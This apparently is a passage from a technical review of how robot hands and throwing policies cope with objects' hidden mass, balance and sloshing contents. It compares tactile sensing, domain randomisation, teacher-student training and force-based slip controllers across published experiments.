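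The camera provides neither estimate for a closed, opaque bottle. It may show the bottle sagging or turning after the robot lifts it, but the robot's fingers can block the view.

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, came closest to comparing the same policy with and without vision. They used the same demonstrations and network design but trained a separate copy for each combination of sensors. On three tasks, they added a wrist camera, pressure-sensing pads on the fingers, or both. Each copy made 60 attempts on a real arm.

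| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker pen out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch raised success more than the wrist camera did on all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. Using both didn't consistently improve on touch alone. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues trained each copy only once.

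Touch helped much less when the cameras already showed what mattered. In a separate test with the wrist camera on, a robot placed a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 attempts with touch and 15 of 25 without it.

None of these policies was fully blind, because two other cameras, one showing the whole scene, stayed on throughout. The experiment therefore measured the value of a close-up view and of touch, but not the effect of removing all vision. Yang and colleagues also didn't vary the weight or balance of any object, so the gains from touch may come entirely from better information about contact and position.

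## Training on varied physical properties

Sensors help only if the policy has learned to respond to what they measure. If every simulated bottle weighs the same, training never rewards the policy for adjusting to a bottle's weight. Domain randomisation changes the bottle's properties between attempts, so a policy that adjusts to them can earn more reward. Whether the policy learns to do this depends on the task, the range of properties, and whether its inputs distinguish one bottle from another.

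### What the training maximises

At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws a set of properties p from a distribution D. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = average over p from D of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, p],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The designers choose D. If they keep the centre of mass fixed, a policy can score perfectly in training without being able to handle any other position.

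If a policy trains on equal numbers of full and half-full opaque bottles and can't tell them apart, it can still hold both by always pressing with 18 newtons per finger. In the earlier example, the half-full bottle tilted at 30° needed about 17 newtons per finger, and the full one needed just over 6. The policy squeezes the full bottle harder than necessary, which is a problem only if the bottle is fragile or the gripper is too weak.

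Throwing has no such safe choice. The fingers must move at 3.00 m/s to throw the full bottle 92 cm, but at 2.83 m/s to throw the half-full one that far if its contents are frozen and its base points outward. At a speed halfway between, the full bottle lands about 5 cm short and the half-full one nearly 6 cm too far.

The reward determines which speed the policy learns. If only landings within 5 cm count, the best policy uses the right speed for one of the bottles and succeeds half the time. If the reward is based on the squared miss distance, the best speed is near the middle of the two and misses with both bottles. *Whole-Body Dynamic Throwing with Legged Manipulators* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2024) uses a reward that falls in proportion to the miss distance. With that reward, every speed from 2.83 to 3.00 m/s would score about the same in this example.

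The width of D matters too. Suppose the centre of mass varies evenly on either side of the fingers, along the line from the hand's centre of rotation, and the policy always makes the 3 m/s throw that suits a balanced bottle. The table shows how often the bottle would land within 5 cm of the target.

| Largest shift in training | Hand turning at 4 rad/s | Hand turning at 14 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 100% | 100% |
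| 1.5 cm | 100% | 39% |
| 4.5 cm | 45% | 13% |

Luo and colleagues used centre-of-mass shifts of up to 0.5 cm for their blind four-fingered hand. A throwing policy trained on that range could ignore the centre of mass and still succeed every time, so training would not reward it for detecting the shift. A wider range would, but the policy can benefit only if its inputs contain the information needed to detect the shift.

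### How memory changes the result

A policy that keeps a record of recent readings can treat the two bottles differently. If the arm's controller has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the full bottle pulls the hand about 3 mm lower than the half-full one. The policy can use that difference, measured during the lift, to choose the swing speed.

In this two-bottle example, a policy can infer balance from weight because the lighter bottle is always the bottom-heavy one. Designers often vary mass and centre of mass independently, which removes this relationship. A policy trained that way learns not to infer balance from weight, even though it could do so for real bottles. Drawing a fill level at random and calculating both properties from it would preserve the relationship.

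Learning to estimate hidden properties and learning to move at the same time is difficult, so researchers often train a teacher and then a student, as Lee, Choi and colleagues did for their blind gripper. The teacher learns in simulation with the true properties among its inputs. The student learns to copy it from a history hₜ of recent readings and commands, by minimising the average of

‖π_student(hₜ) − π_teacher(oₜ, p)‖².

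The best possible student outputs the average of the teacher's actions over all properties that could have produced that history. This average is the teacher's own action if the properties can be determined from the history, and the compromise speed if the history contains no information about them.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced an influential version of teacher-student training for a four-legged robot in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*. Their teacher compressed properties such as payload, centre of mass and ground friction into a short list of numbers, z, and used z and the robot's current state to choose the robot's movements. A second network then learned to estimate z from recent joint readings and commands. It trained while the simulated robot walked using these estimates, so its training data included situations caused by its own errors.

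On the real robot, the estimates adapted within a fraction of a second. In simulation, the adapting robot did better than a policy trained on the same variation without an estimate of z, and nearly as well as the teacher. The first comparison helps separate the benefit of estimating properties from the benefit of varied training.

Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a robot hand in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*. The teacher received the object's position, size, mass, friction and centre of mass. Training used only simulated cylinders, but the real hand rotated dozens of objects of different shapes and weights without further training, using only its joint readings and commands. Rotation suits this method because the object keeps pressing on the fingers, so the hand can keep correcting its estimate of the object's properties, whereas a throwing robot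 has only the lift and a short swing in which to do so.

A student that copies a teacher also won't learn to tilt an upright bottle to find out how low its centre of mass is, because the teacher is given that information and doesn't need to tilt the bottle. With further training by reinforcement learning, the student could learn to make a small test movement, provided the reward for an accurate throw outweighs the time the movement takes.

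### A recent successor in grasping

In *Morphometric Imitation*, Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) converted recordings of people picking up ten kinds of object into movements for robot hands. For each kind of object, a teacher policy learned in simulation to correct the converted movements. It received the object's mass, friction, size and centre of mass, which varied between attempts.

If an object's centre of mass lies outside the area on which it rests, the object tips over before the robot reaches it. When Sadjadpour and colleagues varied the centre of mass, they therefore sampled only positions that kept the object stable on the table. They also applied random pushes and twists to the object during training. A twist loads the grip much as an off-centre weight does, so the twists may also have prepared the policy for imbalance.

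The student learned from 10,000 of the teacher's simulated attempts with each kind of object. It received depth-camera measurements of the scene from the current and previous steps, the current joint positions and the previous command, but none of the physical properties. The gap between the previous command and the current joint positions gives the student some indication of the load.

| | All ten kinds | Cube | Hammer | Wineglass |
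|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, simulation | 91.8% | 92.1% | 83.8% | 92.2% |
| Student, simulation | 93.8% | 76.6% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
| Student, real hand | 89.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

On average, the student did as well as the teacher without being given the objects' physical properties. It may have inferred them from its inputs, or it may have learned a firm grip that works on nearly all the objects. Training another teacher without the true properties would help distinguish these explanations. If that teacher also succeeded about 92% of the time, the properties would not be needed.

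The same policy lifted three real cups weighing 47, 62 and 382 grams in 10, 9 and 9 of ten attempts, respectively, which is consistent with a firm grip. The heaviest was a soda can, evidently full, so its contents had little room to slosh.

Most of the failures on the real hand came from errors in locating the object or from not opening the hand wide enough, and had little to do with hidden properties. Each object was tested from nine fixed starting positions, and 22 of the 29 failures from those positions occurred in the row nearest the robot.

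At least eight of the 30 real objects were outside the training range of 50 to 400 grams, and the robot lifted these eight in 77 of 80 attempts. But seven of them weighed less than 50 grams, and a grip that suits heavier objects easily holds a light one. The eighth was a 452-gram hammer, only 13% over the limit, which the robot lifted in nine of ten attempts. These results don't show what would happen with an object twice as heavy as any in training.

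### Policies that vary mass but not balance

Other recent projects vary fewer of the object's properties.

| Source | Task | Object's mass | Friction | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadjadpour and colleagues | Grasp and lift | 50 to 400 g | Varied | Varied |
| Lee, Lee and colleagues | Grasp and lift | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal | 0.6 to 1.0, on the robot's surfaces | Not listed |
| Dong and colleagues | Catch and grip | Varied | Varied | Not listed |
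| Munn and colleagues | Throw | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The second row covers *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained one network for the arm and another for a five-fingered hand. The networks received the object's position, orientation and outer dimensions, along with the robot's current joint readings and previous commands, but no earlier history. During training, they also stretched objects by up to 20% along each axis. Stretching moves the centre of mass only by changing the visible outline, so it doesn't produce two objects that look the same but balance differently.

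A mass range of 20% either way is narrow for containers. For the full 0.63 kg bottle it would run from 0.50 to 0.76 kg, which excludes the half-full bottle at 0.33 kg. The real hand lifted 22 of 26 unfamiliar objects within a few attempts. It failed with a flat plate, a thin screwdriver, a chess piece and a slippery metal sheet. Shape explains most of these failures. The slippery sheet is the clearest case in which a hidden property mattered, and Lee and colleagues point out that the hand had no touch sensing to detect the slip.

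In *Closing the Reality Gap* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2025), a five-fingered hand learned to grip by catching simulated objects that fell into its upturned palm. The objects varied in mass, size, shape and friction. The task description includes objects with different mass distributions, but the list of randomised properties doesn't include the centre of mass. Objects of different shapes have different centres of mass, so the policy probably trained on some variation in this property, but only as a result of differences in shape.

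The same group used the simulator's extra information in another way when training the hand to rotate a cube. During reinforcement learning, a second network called a critic predicts how much reward the policy will earn, and the policy learns from those predictions. Only the critic received the cube's speed and rate of rotation. This makes learning more efficient, but the robot does not use the critic after training.

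Munn and colleagues' humanoid learned to throw a ball using its whole body. Training varied the robot's body mass by up to 0.5 kg, its starting position and its sensor noise, but none of the listed variations changed the ball's properties. The simulator fixed the ball to the hand until 100 milliseconds after the release command, so the ball could not slip or pivot in the fingers. The policy therefore could not learn how a load affects the release.

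In five real throws at a target 4 metres away, the robot missed by an average of 80 cm, or 20% of the distance, which corresponds to an error of about 10% in release speed. The misplaced centre of mass in the earlier half-full bottle example caused an error of only 6%, so this robot's other errors would probably hide the effect of an object's balance. The robot was about as accurate while carrying a 1.25 kg payload, two and a half times the variation in body mass it had trained on. This suggests that the policy tolerates extra weight on the robot, but doesn't show whether it would tolerate a heavier or unbalanced ball.

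### Training with and without variation

None of these four projects trained a second copy of its policy without the physical variation, so high success on a real robot doesn't show that varied training caused it. When Sadjadpour and colleagues removed contact information from their teacher's training, success with the same five-fingered hand fell from 91.8% to 76.6%. Removing object position instead lowered it to 54.3%. The physical properties varied in every version, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of that variation.

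In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI researchers trained a policy with memory to turn a block in a simulated robot hand while varying mass, friction and many other properties. On a real hand, the policy typically reached more than ten target orientations in a row. A policy trained without this variation usually failed to reach the first one.

This is strong evidence that randomisation can help a policy move from simulation to a real hand. It doesn't show which kind of variation helped, because the second copy also trained without the sensor noise and motor variation that the first had. The experiment also didn't test a block with its weight moved to one side.

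To measure how much varying the centre of mass helps, researchers would need to train two copies of a policy, one with the centre of mass fixed and one with it varied, keeping everything else the same. They could then test both on real objects that weigh and look the same but balance differently. For throwing, they would also need to compare policies with and without memory, since the two-bottle example suggests that variation alone would not be enough.

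### The cost of a wide range

A policy that can't tell an object's mass or centre of mass has to grip every object hard enough to hold the most demanding one in its training range. For example, a two-finger gripper with pads of 1 cm radius and a friction coefficient of 0.5 might handle objects of 50 to 400 grams, with the centre of mass up to 2 cm from the grip. The heaviest, most off-centre object needs 12.4 newtons per finger, while the lightest balanced object needs 0.5. A policy that always applies 12.4 newtons squeezes the lightest balanced object about 25 times harder than necessary.

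A limit on force can prevent this, but it may make the heaviest objects impossible to hold. Sadjadpour and colleagues ended a simulated attempt whenever the contact force passed a threshold. If the threshold in this example were 10 newtons, no policy could hold the worst object, even with perfect information. Including such objects in training would lower the measured success rate without improving the policy.

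Wide ranges also make learning slower. The same movement can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next because the object changed, so training takes more attempts to determine whether the movement is good. One remedy is to begin with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. Munn and colleagues did this with target distance, increasing it by 1% of the range each time the policy met set standards of accuracy and stability. Designers could widen the range of masses or offsets in the same way.

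Poor results with wide ranges may also be due to the policy's design. When Lee and colleagues used a single network to control every joint of the arm and five-fingered hand directly, it succeeded in 13.2% of simulated attempts. With separate networks for the arm and hand, and a conventional controller to calculate the joint movements, the success rate was 81.4%. A group that tried only the first design might wrongly conclude that its range of objects was too wide.

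Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Dong and colleagues describe policies that learn precarious two-finger pinches because simulated friction is unrealistic. Randomising friction makes these pinches less reliable in simulation, but it doesn't help if the simulator's contact model is wrong at every setting. They also warn that masses and frictions outside the training range can still cause failures, because each error takes the hand into less familiar situations.

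### Why a fixed value doesn't prepare a policy for water

Simulators mostly treat objects as rigid, and domain randomisation usually samples each physical property once per attempt. A policy trained this way may learn to estimate the centre of mass during the lift and rely on that estimate for the rest of the throw. This works for a bottle with a metal weight glued inside, but if the bottle contains water, the water moves as soon as the robot tilts it and the estimate is out of date.

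Even a policy that keeps updating its estimate may react too slowly. If it averages readings over the last half second, its estimate lags by about a quarter of a second, and the swing in the earlier example lasted only 0.3 seconds. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the lag but make the estimate more sensitive to sensor noise. In training with fixed properties, a longer period is nearly always better, so the policy learns to average over too long a period for liquids.

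The random pushes that Sadjadpour and colleagues applied change during an attempt, but they don't depend on what the robot does. Sloshing depends on how the robot moves, so a policy could learn to limit it by accelerating more gently. To learn this, the policy needs a simulated object whose contents respond to the robot's movements. A full fluid simulation would be slow, but a weight that slides or swings inside the bottle could reproduce the main effect with much less computation.

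### Varied demonstrations with missing information

The same problem can make fine-tuning fail, in which a model that has already learned many tasks trains further on new demonstrations. Suppose half the demonstrations show a full bottle thrown at 3.00 m/s and the other half show a half-full bottle thrown at 2.83 m/s. Every throw lands on target, but the model's inputs don't indicate how heavy the bottle is.

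A model that minimises squared error learns the average speed and misses with both bottles by 5 or 6 cm. Many recent models instead sample actions in proportion to how often they appear in the data. Such a model uses the right speed half the time and misses by 10 or 11 cm the other half. Doubling the demonstrations makes either model copy the data more precisely, but gives it no information about which bottle the robot is holding. Models without a force sensor face this problem with the training throws in PhyDEX.

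Recorded commands can hide the problem during training. A demonstrator who knows that a bottle is half full may start the swing more slowly. If the model receives the previous command as an input, it can predict the next one accurately by continuing at the same speed. When the model controls the robot, the previous command is its own prediction, and it continues at that speed whether or not the speed suits the bottle. The student in *Morphometric Imitation* also received the previous command, and its high success rate suggests that this did little harm when lifting, but a throw would tolerate less error.

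The designers can remove this false clue by letting the student act in simulation and recording what the teacher would have done at each step. The student then has to infer the weight from its other inputs. If those inputs contain no information about the weight, the student's error will stay high, and the designers can see before any real throws that the policy needs another sensor or a test movement.

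## Sensing the load and correcting the grip

A robot can use force readings in two ways. It can estimate the object's mass and balance point, for instance 330 grams and 4.5 cm below the fingers, and use those numbers to plan its grip and swing. Or it can skip the estimate and press harder whenever a finger comes close to slipping. Estimating takes time and assumes that the object won't change afterwards, but it is necessary for planning a throw. Pressing harder works regardless of why the load grew, but it only helps the robot keep hold of the object.

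### Mass and balance from one sensor

Suppose a sensor at the wrist measures a force f and a torque τ while the arm is still. Once the robot subtracts the gripper's own weight, f is the weight of the object, so

m = |f| / g.

The torque is τ = r × f, where r is the vector from the sensor to the centre of mass. The part of r that runs along the vertical adds nothing, because the cross product of two parallel vectors is zero. Only the horizontal part can be recovered:

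r_horizontal = (f × τ) / |f|².

One reading therefore places the centre of mass somewhere on a vertical line. If the robot tilts the object, gravity points in a new direction relative to the hand, and a second reading gives a second line that crosses the first at the centre of mass. Turning the object about a vertical axis doesn't help, because gravity keeps the same direction relative to the hand.

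In the earlier example of the half-full bottle, the water is frozen in the base and the fingers grip the bottle at mid-height. When the bottle is upright, it exerts a force of 3.24 newtons and no torque about the fingers, so the readings show only that the centre of mass is directly above or below the grip. When the bottle is tilted by 30°, it exerts a torque of 0.073 newton-metres. Dividing this torque by 3.24 × sin 30° gives a distance of 4.5 cm between the grip and the centre of mass.

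The tilt has to be large enough to limit the effect of sensor error. Huang and colleagues, who use the same two-line method with fingertip sensors, report maximum sensor errors of 0.1 newtons in force and 1 newton-millimetre in torque. For this bottle, a torque error of that size shifts the estimate by 0.6 mm at a tilt of 30°, but by 3.5 mm at 5°. The force error shifts it by as much as another 1.4 mm and puts the mass off by about 10 grams.

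The arm also has to keep still or correct for its motion. If it accelerates upward at 10 m/s², the sensor reads about twice the true weight. Ke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the measured force by g/(g + a), where a is the acceleration taken from the hand's motion.

### Why moving liquid breaks the calculation

The two lines cross at the centre of mass only if that point stays in the same place inside the object. Water moves when the robot tilts the bottle, so each line passes through a different centre of mass, even if the robot waits for the water to settle before each reading. The table shows what the robot would calculate from one upright and one tilted reading taken this way.

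| Tilt from upright at the second reading | Calculated distance below the grip, frozen | Calculated distance, liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4.5 cm | 4.3 cm |
| 60° | 4.5 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 80° | 4.5 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 90° (level) | 4.5 cm | 0 cm |

A robot that took its second reading with the bottle level would conclude that the bottle balances at the fingers.

Waiting for the water to settle doesn't help once the swing begins. Water in an upright cylinder of radius R rocks from side to side at a frequency of about √(1.84 g/R) / 2π, or nearly four times a second for this bottle, so one cycle takes about as long as the 0.3-second swing. The sensor also measures the force of the water on the walls, and a single reading can't separate that force from a change in balance.

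The measured weight is still correct once the water settles. Given the bottle's shape and empty mass, the robot can calculate the fill level from this weight, and then where the water will lie at any tilt. The resulting centre of mass is usable for slow movements but not for fast ones.

### SwingBot and early regrasping

*SwingBot* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had a robot find out how an object would swing before swinging it. The robot held the object in a two-finger gripper with GelSight, a soft fingertip whose built-in camera tracks how the surface stretches. It tilted the object to 20° and 45°, then loosened its grip slightly and shook the object back and forth by 5°. Tilting showed the load and the torque it produced, and shaking mainly showed the friction.

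A neural network compressed these readings into a short list of numbers, which it used to predict the outcome of a swing-up. In this movement, the arm flicks the object upward and reverses, while the fingers loosen to let the object turn in the grip and then tighten again. The robot chose only how far to loosen the fingers. It ran a range of settings through the network and picked the one whose predicted angle was closest to the target.

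The experimenters built 33 objects from interchangeable handles, a rod and small weights. Moving a weight along the rod changed the balance but not the total mass, and the same command then swung the object to a different angle. The robot practised 50 swings with each object. On new combinations of these familiar parts, the average error was 17.2°, for targets between 0° and 200°. This result is weak evidence of how accurately the robot would swing an object with a new shape.

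Other early work used touch to find a better place to hold the object. In the 2020 study of slipping tools and boxes, Feng and colleagues' robot used slips during a lift to choose a new grip closer to the centre of mass.

### Reusing force readings from an earlier grasp

A robot has to lift an unknown object slowly, because the load on its fingers rises until the table no longer carries any of the weight. If the grip doesn't tighten fast enough to match the load, the object slips. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most controllers repeat this cautious lift every time, even with an object the robot has just put down.

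The robot made its first grasp slowly. It slid its fingers slightly over the surface to measure friction, lifted the object while keeping its squeeze 10% above the calculated minimum, and then worked out the object's weight and centre of mass. On the next grasp, it calculated the peak load for the new position and, before lifting, squeezed hard enough to hold that load. The calculation takes about 26 milliseconds for each candidate position.

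The speed test used a plastic column with an iron block added so that its balance point was unknown at the start. With feedback alone, the fastest successful lift was 1 mm per second. With the stored values, the robot lifted at 10 mm per second at three different distances from the middle, and the grip force stayed above what the object needed.

That is still 300 times slower than the 3 m/s swing in the throwing examples. The method also assumes that the centre of mass matches the estimate from the first lift, which failed with the half-full juice bottle.

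### Learning properties from human grasps

*ViTacPhys* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the calculation with a learned estimate. One person wearing pressure sensors on three fingertips and a camera on the wrist grasped 60 everyday objects 1,800 times, half with a plain lift and half with a sideways shake. A network learned to classify each object's mass and friction as low, medium or high and to estimate its stiffness, but not its centre of mass. Before contact, a language model writes a description of the object from five camera frames.

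The network classified unfamiliar objects correctly by mass 87.5% of the time and by friction 97.5% of the time, as long as its training had included other objects of the same type. With the language model's description alone, accuracy on mass fell to 54.2%, so the network relies heavily on the contact readings to classify mass.

Liu and colleagues then gave a robot hand the same kind of sensors, retrained the network partly on robot data, and fed the network's estimates to a grasping policy. The most relevant test used six pairs of objects that looked alike but had different properties. The network got mass right 78.0% of the time and friction 82.7%. A network trained on the same retraining data, but not first on the human recordings, was right 41.2% and 68.7% of the time.

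The robot tried to grasp each of these 12 objects three times. Using the estimates, it lifted and held the object in 30 of 36 attempts, compared with 23 for ACT, a standard imitation policy without them. That difference could be due to chance. The gap doubled to 14 attempts when success also required not visibly crushing soft objects, so about half of the benefit came from a gentler grip rather than a more secure one. When given the objects' true properties, the policy lifted and held the object in 33 attempts.

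Another policy, ViTacFormer, received touch readings directly but failed with most objects. A policy evidently won't always use an added sensor well, although differences in design or tuning could also explain this result.

Learning weight from fingertip pressure has a possible weakness. The sensors measure only the force pressing into the finger, not the downward pull. A person squeezes a heavy object harder, so the pressure partly reflects the person's own estimate of the weight. When the robot is in control, its policy sets the squeeze using the network's estimate, so an early mistake could produce pressure that seems to confirm it. Using the true properties brought only a small gain, which suggests that this problem did limited harm in these tests.

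### Keeping each finger below its friction limit

A robot needs less information to react than to estimate. In their review, Xiang and colleagues note that even a very rough reading of a force's direction can guide a robot fitting a peg into a hole. Preventing slip is harder, because directly comparing sideways and pressing forces requires accurate readings and a known friction coefficient. Many systems instead detect signs of slip such as vibration, small movements or stretching of the fingertip.

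TacDexGrasp, by Ke and colleagues, does make the direct comparison. Their four-fingered hand has a sensor in each fingertip that measures force in three dimensions. At each finger, the controller keeps

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force,

where μ is its running estimate of the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this rule form a cone around the pressing direction. At every step, the controller looks for the set of finger forces that comes closest to balancing the object's weight, with small penalties for large forces and sudden changes, while staying inside all the cones. This kind of problem is called second-order cone programming, and a modern solver needs about 10 milliseconds for it.

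The controller can set only how hard each finger presses, because the sideways forces depend on how the object loads the fingers. It therefore also requires each finger to press with at least its measured sideways force divided by the friction coefficient μ. If μ is 0.5 and one finger carries 0.6 newtons sideways, that finger must press with at least 1.2 newtons. If the object begins to twist and the sideways force on that finger grows to 1.0 newton, the minimum rises to 2.0 newtons.

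The controller limits rotational slip without calculating torque. When an off-centre weight loads the fingers unevenly, the controller presses harder with the finger closest to sliding. By the proof described earlier, a rigid object that doesn't slide at any finger can't turn either, though this doesn't hold for two-finger grippers.

Ke and colleagues tested the controller on 12 objects weighing 20 to 200 grams, with five attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success if the hand lifted the object and carried it for five seconds without a visible slip. The table also gives the peak contact force as a multiple of the object's weight.

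| Controller | Rigid | Soft | Long | All | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP: squeeze after a slip, then relax | 70% | 55% | 25% | 50% | 2.56 |
| BODex: close to a computed position | 100% | 70% | 45% | 72% | 3.10 |
| TacDexGrasp, forces shared by a fixed rule | 60% | 35% | 20% | 38% | 2.20 |
| TacDexGrasp, no correction of force errors | 90% | 60% | 40% | 63% | 2.17 |
| TacDexGrasp, complete | 95% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 1.59 |

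The overall lead over BODex, 50 successes to 43, could be chance. The comparison with the fixed-rule version is more informative, because that version used the same hand and sensors and differed only in how it divided the force among the fingers. With long objects it succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 for the complete controller. COP was at some disadvantage because it normally needs separate settings for each object, but here it used one set for all of them.

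The controller's friction estimate is unreliable. The controller averages the ratio of sideways to pressing force across the fingers and uses the highest recent average. Its estimates ranged from 0.60 to 1.44 times the coefficient that Ke and colleagues had measured separately. At 1.44 times, the controller accepts about 30% less pressing force than it should.

The hand is also weak, exerting at most 2.5 newtons per finger. If the thumb presses against the other three fingers, the pressing forces total at most 5 newtons, which supports about 250 grams at a friction coefficient of 0.5. With that grip, the hand couldn't hold the 330-gram half-full bottle, however well the fingers shared the load. Ke and colleagues attribute some failures with long objects to the force limit and to the sensors, which update only 30 times a second.

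### Learning the contact while holding the object

*Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) uses much simpler hardware: a two-finger gripper with one inexpensive pressure sensor on each finger and no camera. The object has to start between the fingers, so the robot doesn't have to do the searching that makes other blind grasping difficult.

The controller tests each object to find the minimum and maximum safe grip force. It first squeezes the object lightly several times to measure its stiffness, then lifts it with a force suited to that stiffness. While holding the object in the air, it relaxes the grip by 2% at a time until the measured force drops to 75% of the commanded force. It treats this drop as a slip and immediately tightens the grip again. After three trials, it sets the minimum to the average grip force at which the object slipped. It then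 increases the force until the object starts to yield, which sets the maximum.

Next, the robot varies its squeeze for 25 seconds and fits a statistical model of how the force responds when the fingers move. The controller then uses that model to plan a few steps ahead, 100 times a second, and stays inside both limits with a margin for the model's uncertainty. For a silicone block, the average force error was 0.05 newtons, compared with 0.38 for a conventional controller that only corrects errors after they appear. When Han struck a held aluminium block with a rod, the block fell unless the controller included the margin.

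The range of grip forces between slipping and crushing can be narrow. For raw tofu, the controller found a lower limit of 0.5 newtons and an upper limit of 1.3, while its sensors could be off by nearly 0.5 newtons even in firm contact. When Han left out the test for the upper limit, relying on the starting estimate of 2 newtons destroyed the tofu. The test is also risky, because a brittle object might crack before its resistance noticeably drops.

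The lower limit doesn't measure weight. It was higher for a 2.2-gram marshmallow than for the 38.7-gram tofu, because the fingers had to compress the marshmallow before the sensors registered anything. The sensors don't measure torque, so the controller might not detect an off-centre bottle turning between the pads. Ke and colleagues' sensors are better for an unbalanced load, and Han's method is better for a soft object of unknown strength.

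### What changed during the hold

Most of these experiments tested a variety of objects, each of which stayed the same throughout the grasp.

| Source | What the experimenters varied | Changed while the robot held it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mass, centre of mass and friction, using movable weights | No, only between trials |
| Huang and colleagues | A hidden iron block and the position of the grip | No, the block was in place before the first lift |
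| Liu and colleagues | 52 objects, including six look-alike pairs | No |
| Ke and colleagues | 12 objects, plus rice poured into a paper cup | Yes, for the cup only |
| Han | Objects from tofu to copper, plus knocks from outside | No |

In the rice test, Ke and colleagues' robot hand held the cup while someone poured rice into it twice. The controller tightened the grip each time without deforming the cup. This shows that the controller can respond to a growing weight, but it was a single demonstration. Rice also settles where it lands, whereas water would move again with the next tilt. In another demonstration, the weight estimate stayed steady while the hand shook a bottle hard, but Ke and colleagues don't say whether the bottle contained liquid.

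None of the five moved a held object's centre of mass while keeping its weight the same. A small motor that slides a weight inside a closed tube would do this, and would show how quickly each controller responds to a change in balance alone.

### Too little time in a throw

During the swing in the earlier example, the half-full bottle needed about 0.15 newton-metres of resistance to turning, and the pads could supply about 0.10. With that shortfall, the bottle would turn by only 1.3° in the 33 milliseconds between two of Ke and colleagues' sensor readings, but by about 12° if the controller needed three readings to raise the force. ViTacPhys takes longer to collect a full set of readings, because its network works on a one-second record. It can produce an output at first contact by filling the record with copies of the first reading, but the swing ends before new readings have replaced all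 the copies. Han's robot spends 25 seconds on its learning phase alone.

Correcting the grip can also interfere with the release. The object can leave the hand only when the sideways force exceeds the friction limit, so the robot has to switch off a controller that keeps the force below that limit before letting go. Otherwise, the controller would tighten the grip just as the fingers should open. The object may also come free later on throws where the controller has pressed harder, as happened with the block that Dawne and Park had to grip more firmly.

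An estimate made before the swing can still improve the throw. If the robot knows a solid object's centre of mass to within 2 mm, that error alone makes a one-metre throw miss by about 5 mm when the hand turns at 4 rad/s, or 1.5 cm at 14 rad/s. For the half-full bottle, calculating 4.0 cm instead of 4.5 cm would add a miss of about 1.3 cm at the slower rate and 4 cm at the faster one, not counting any movement of the water during the swing.
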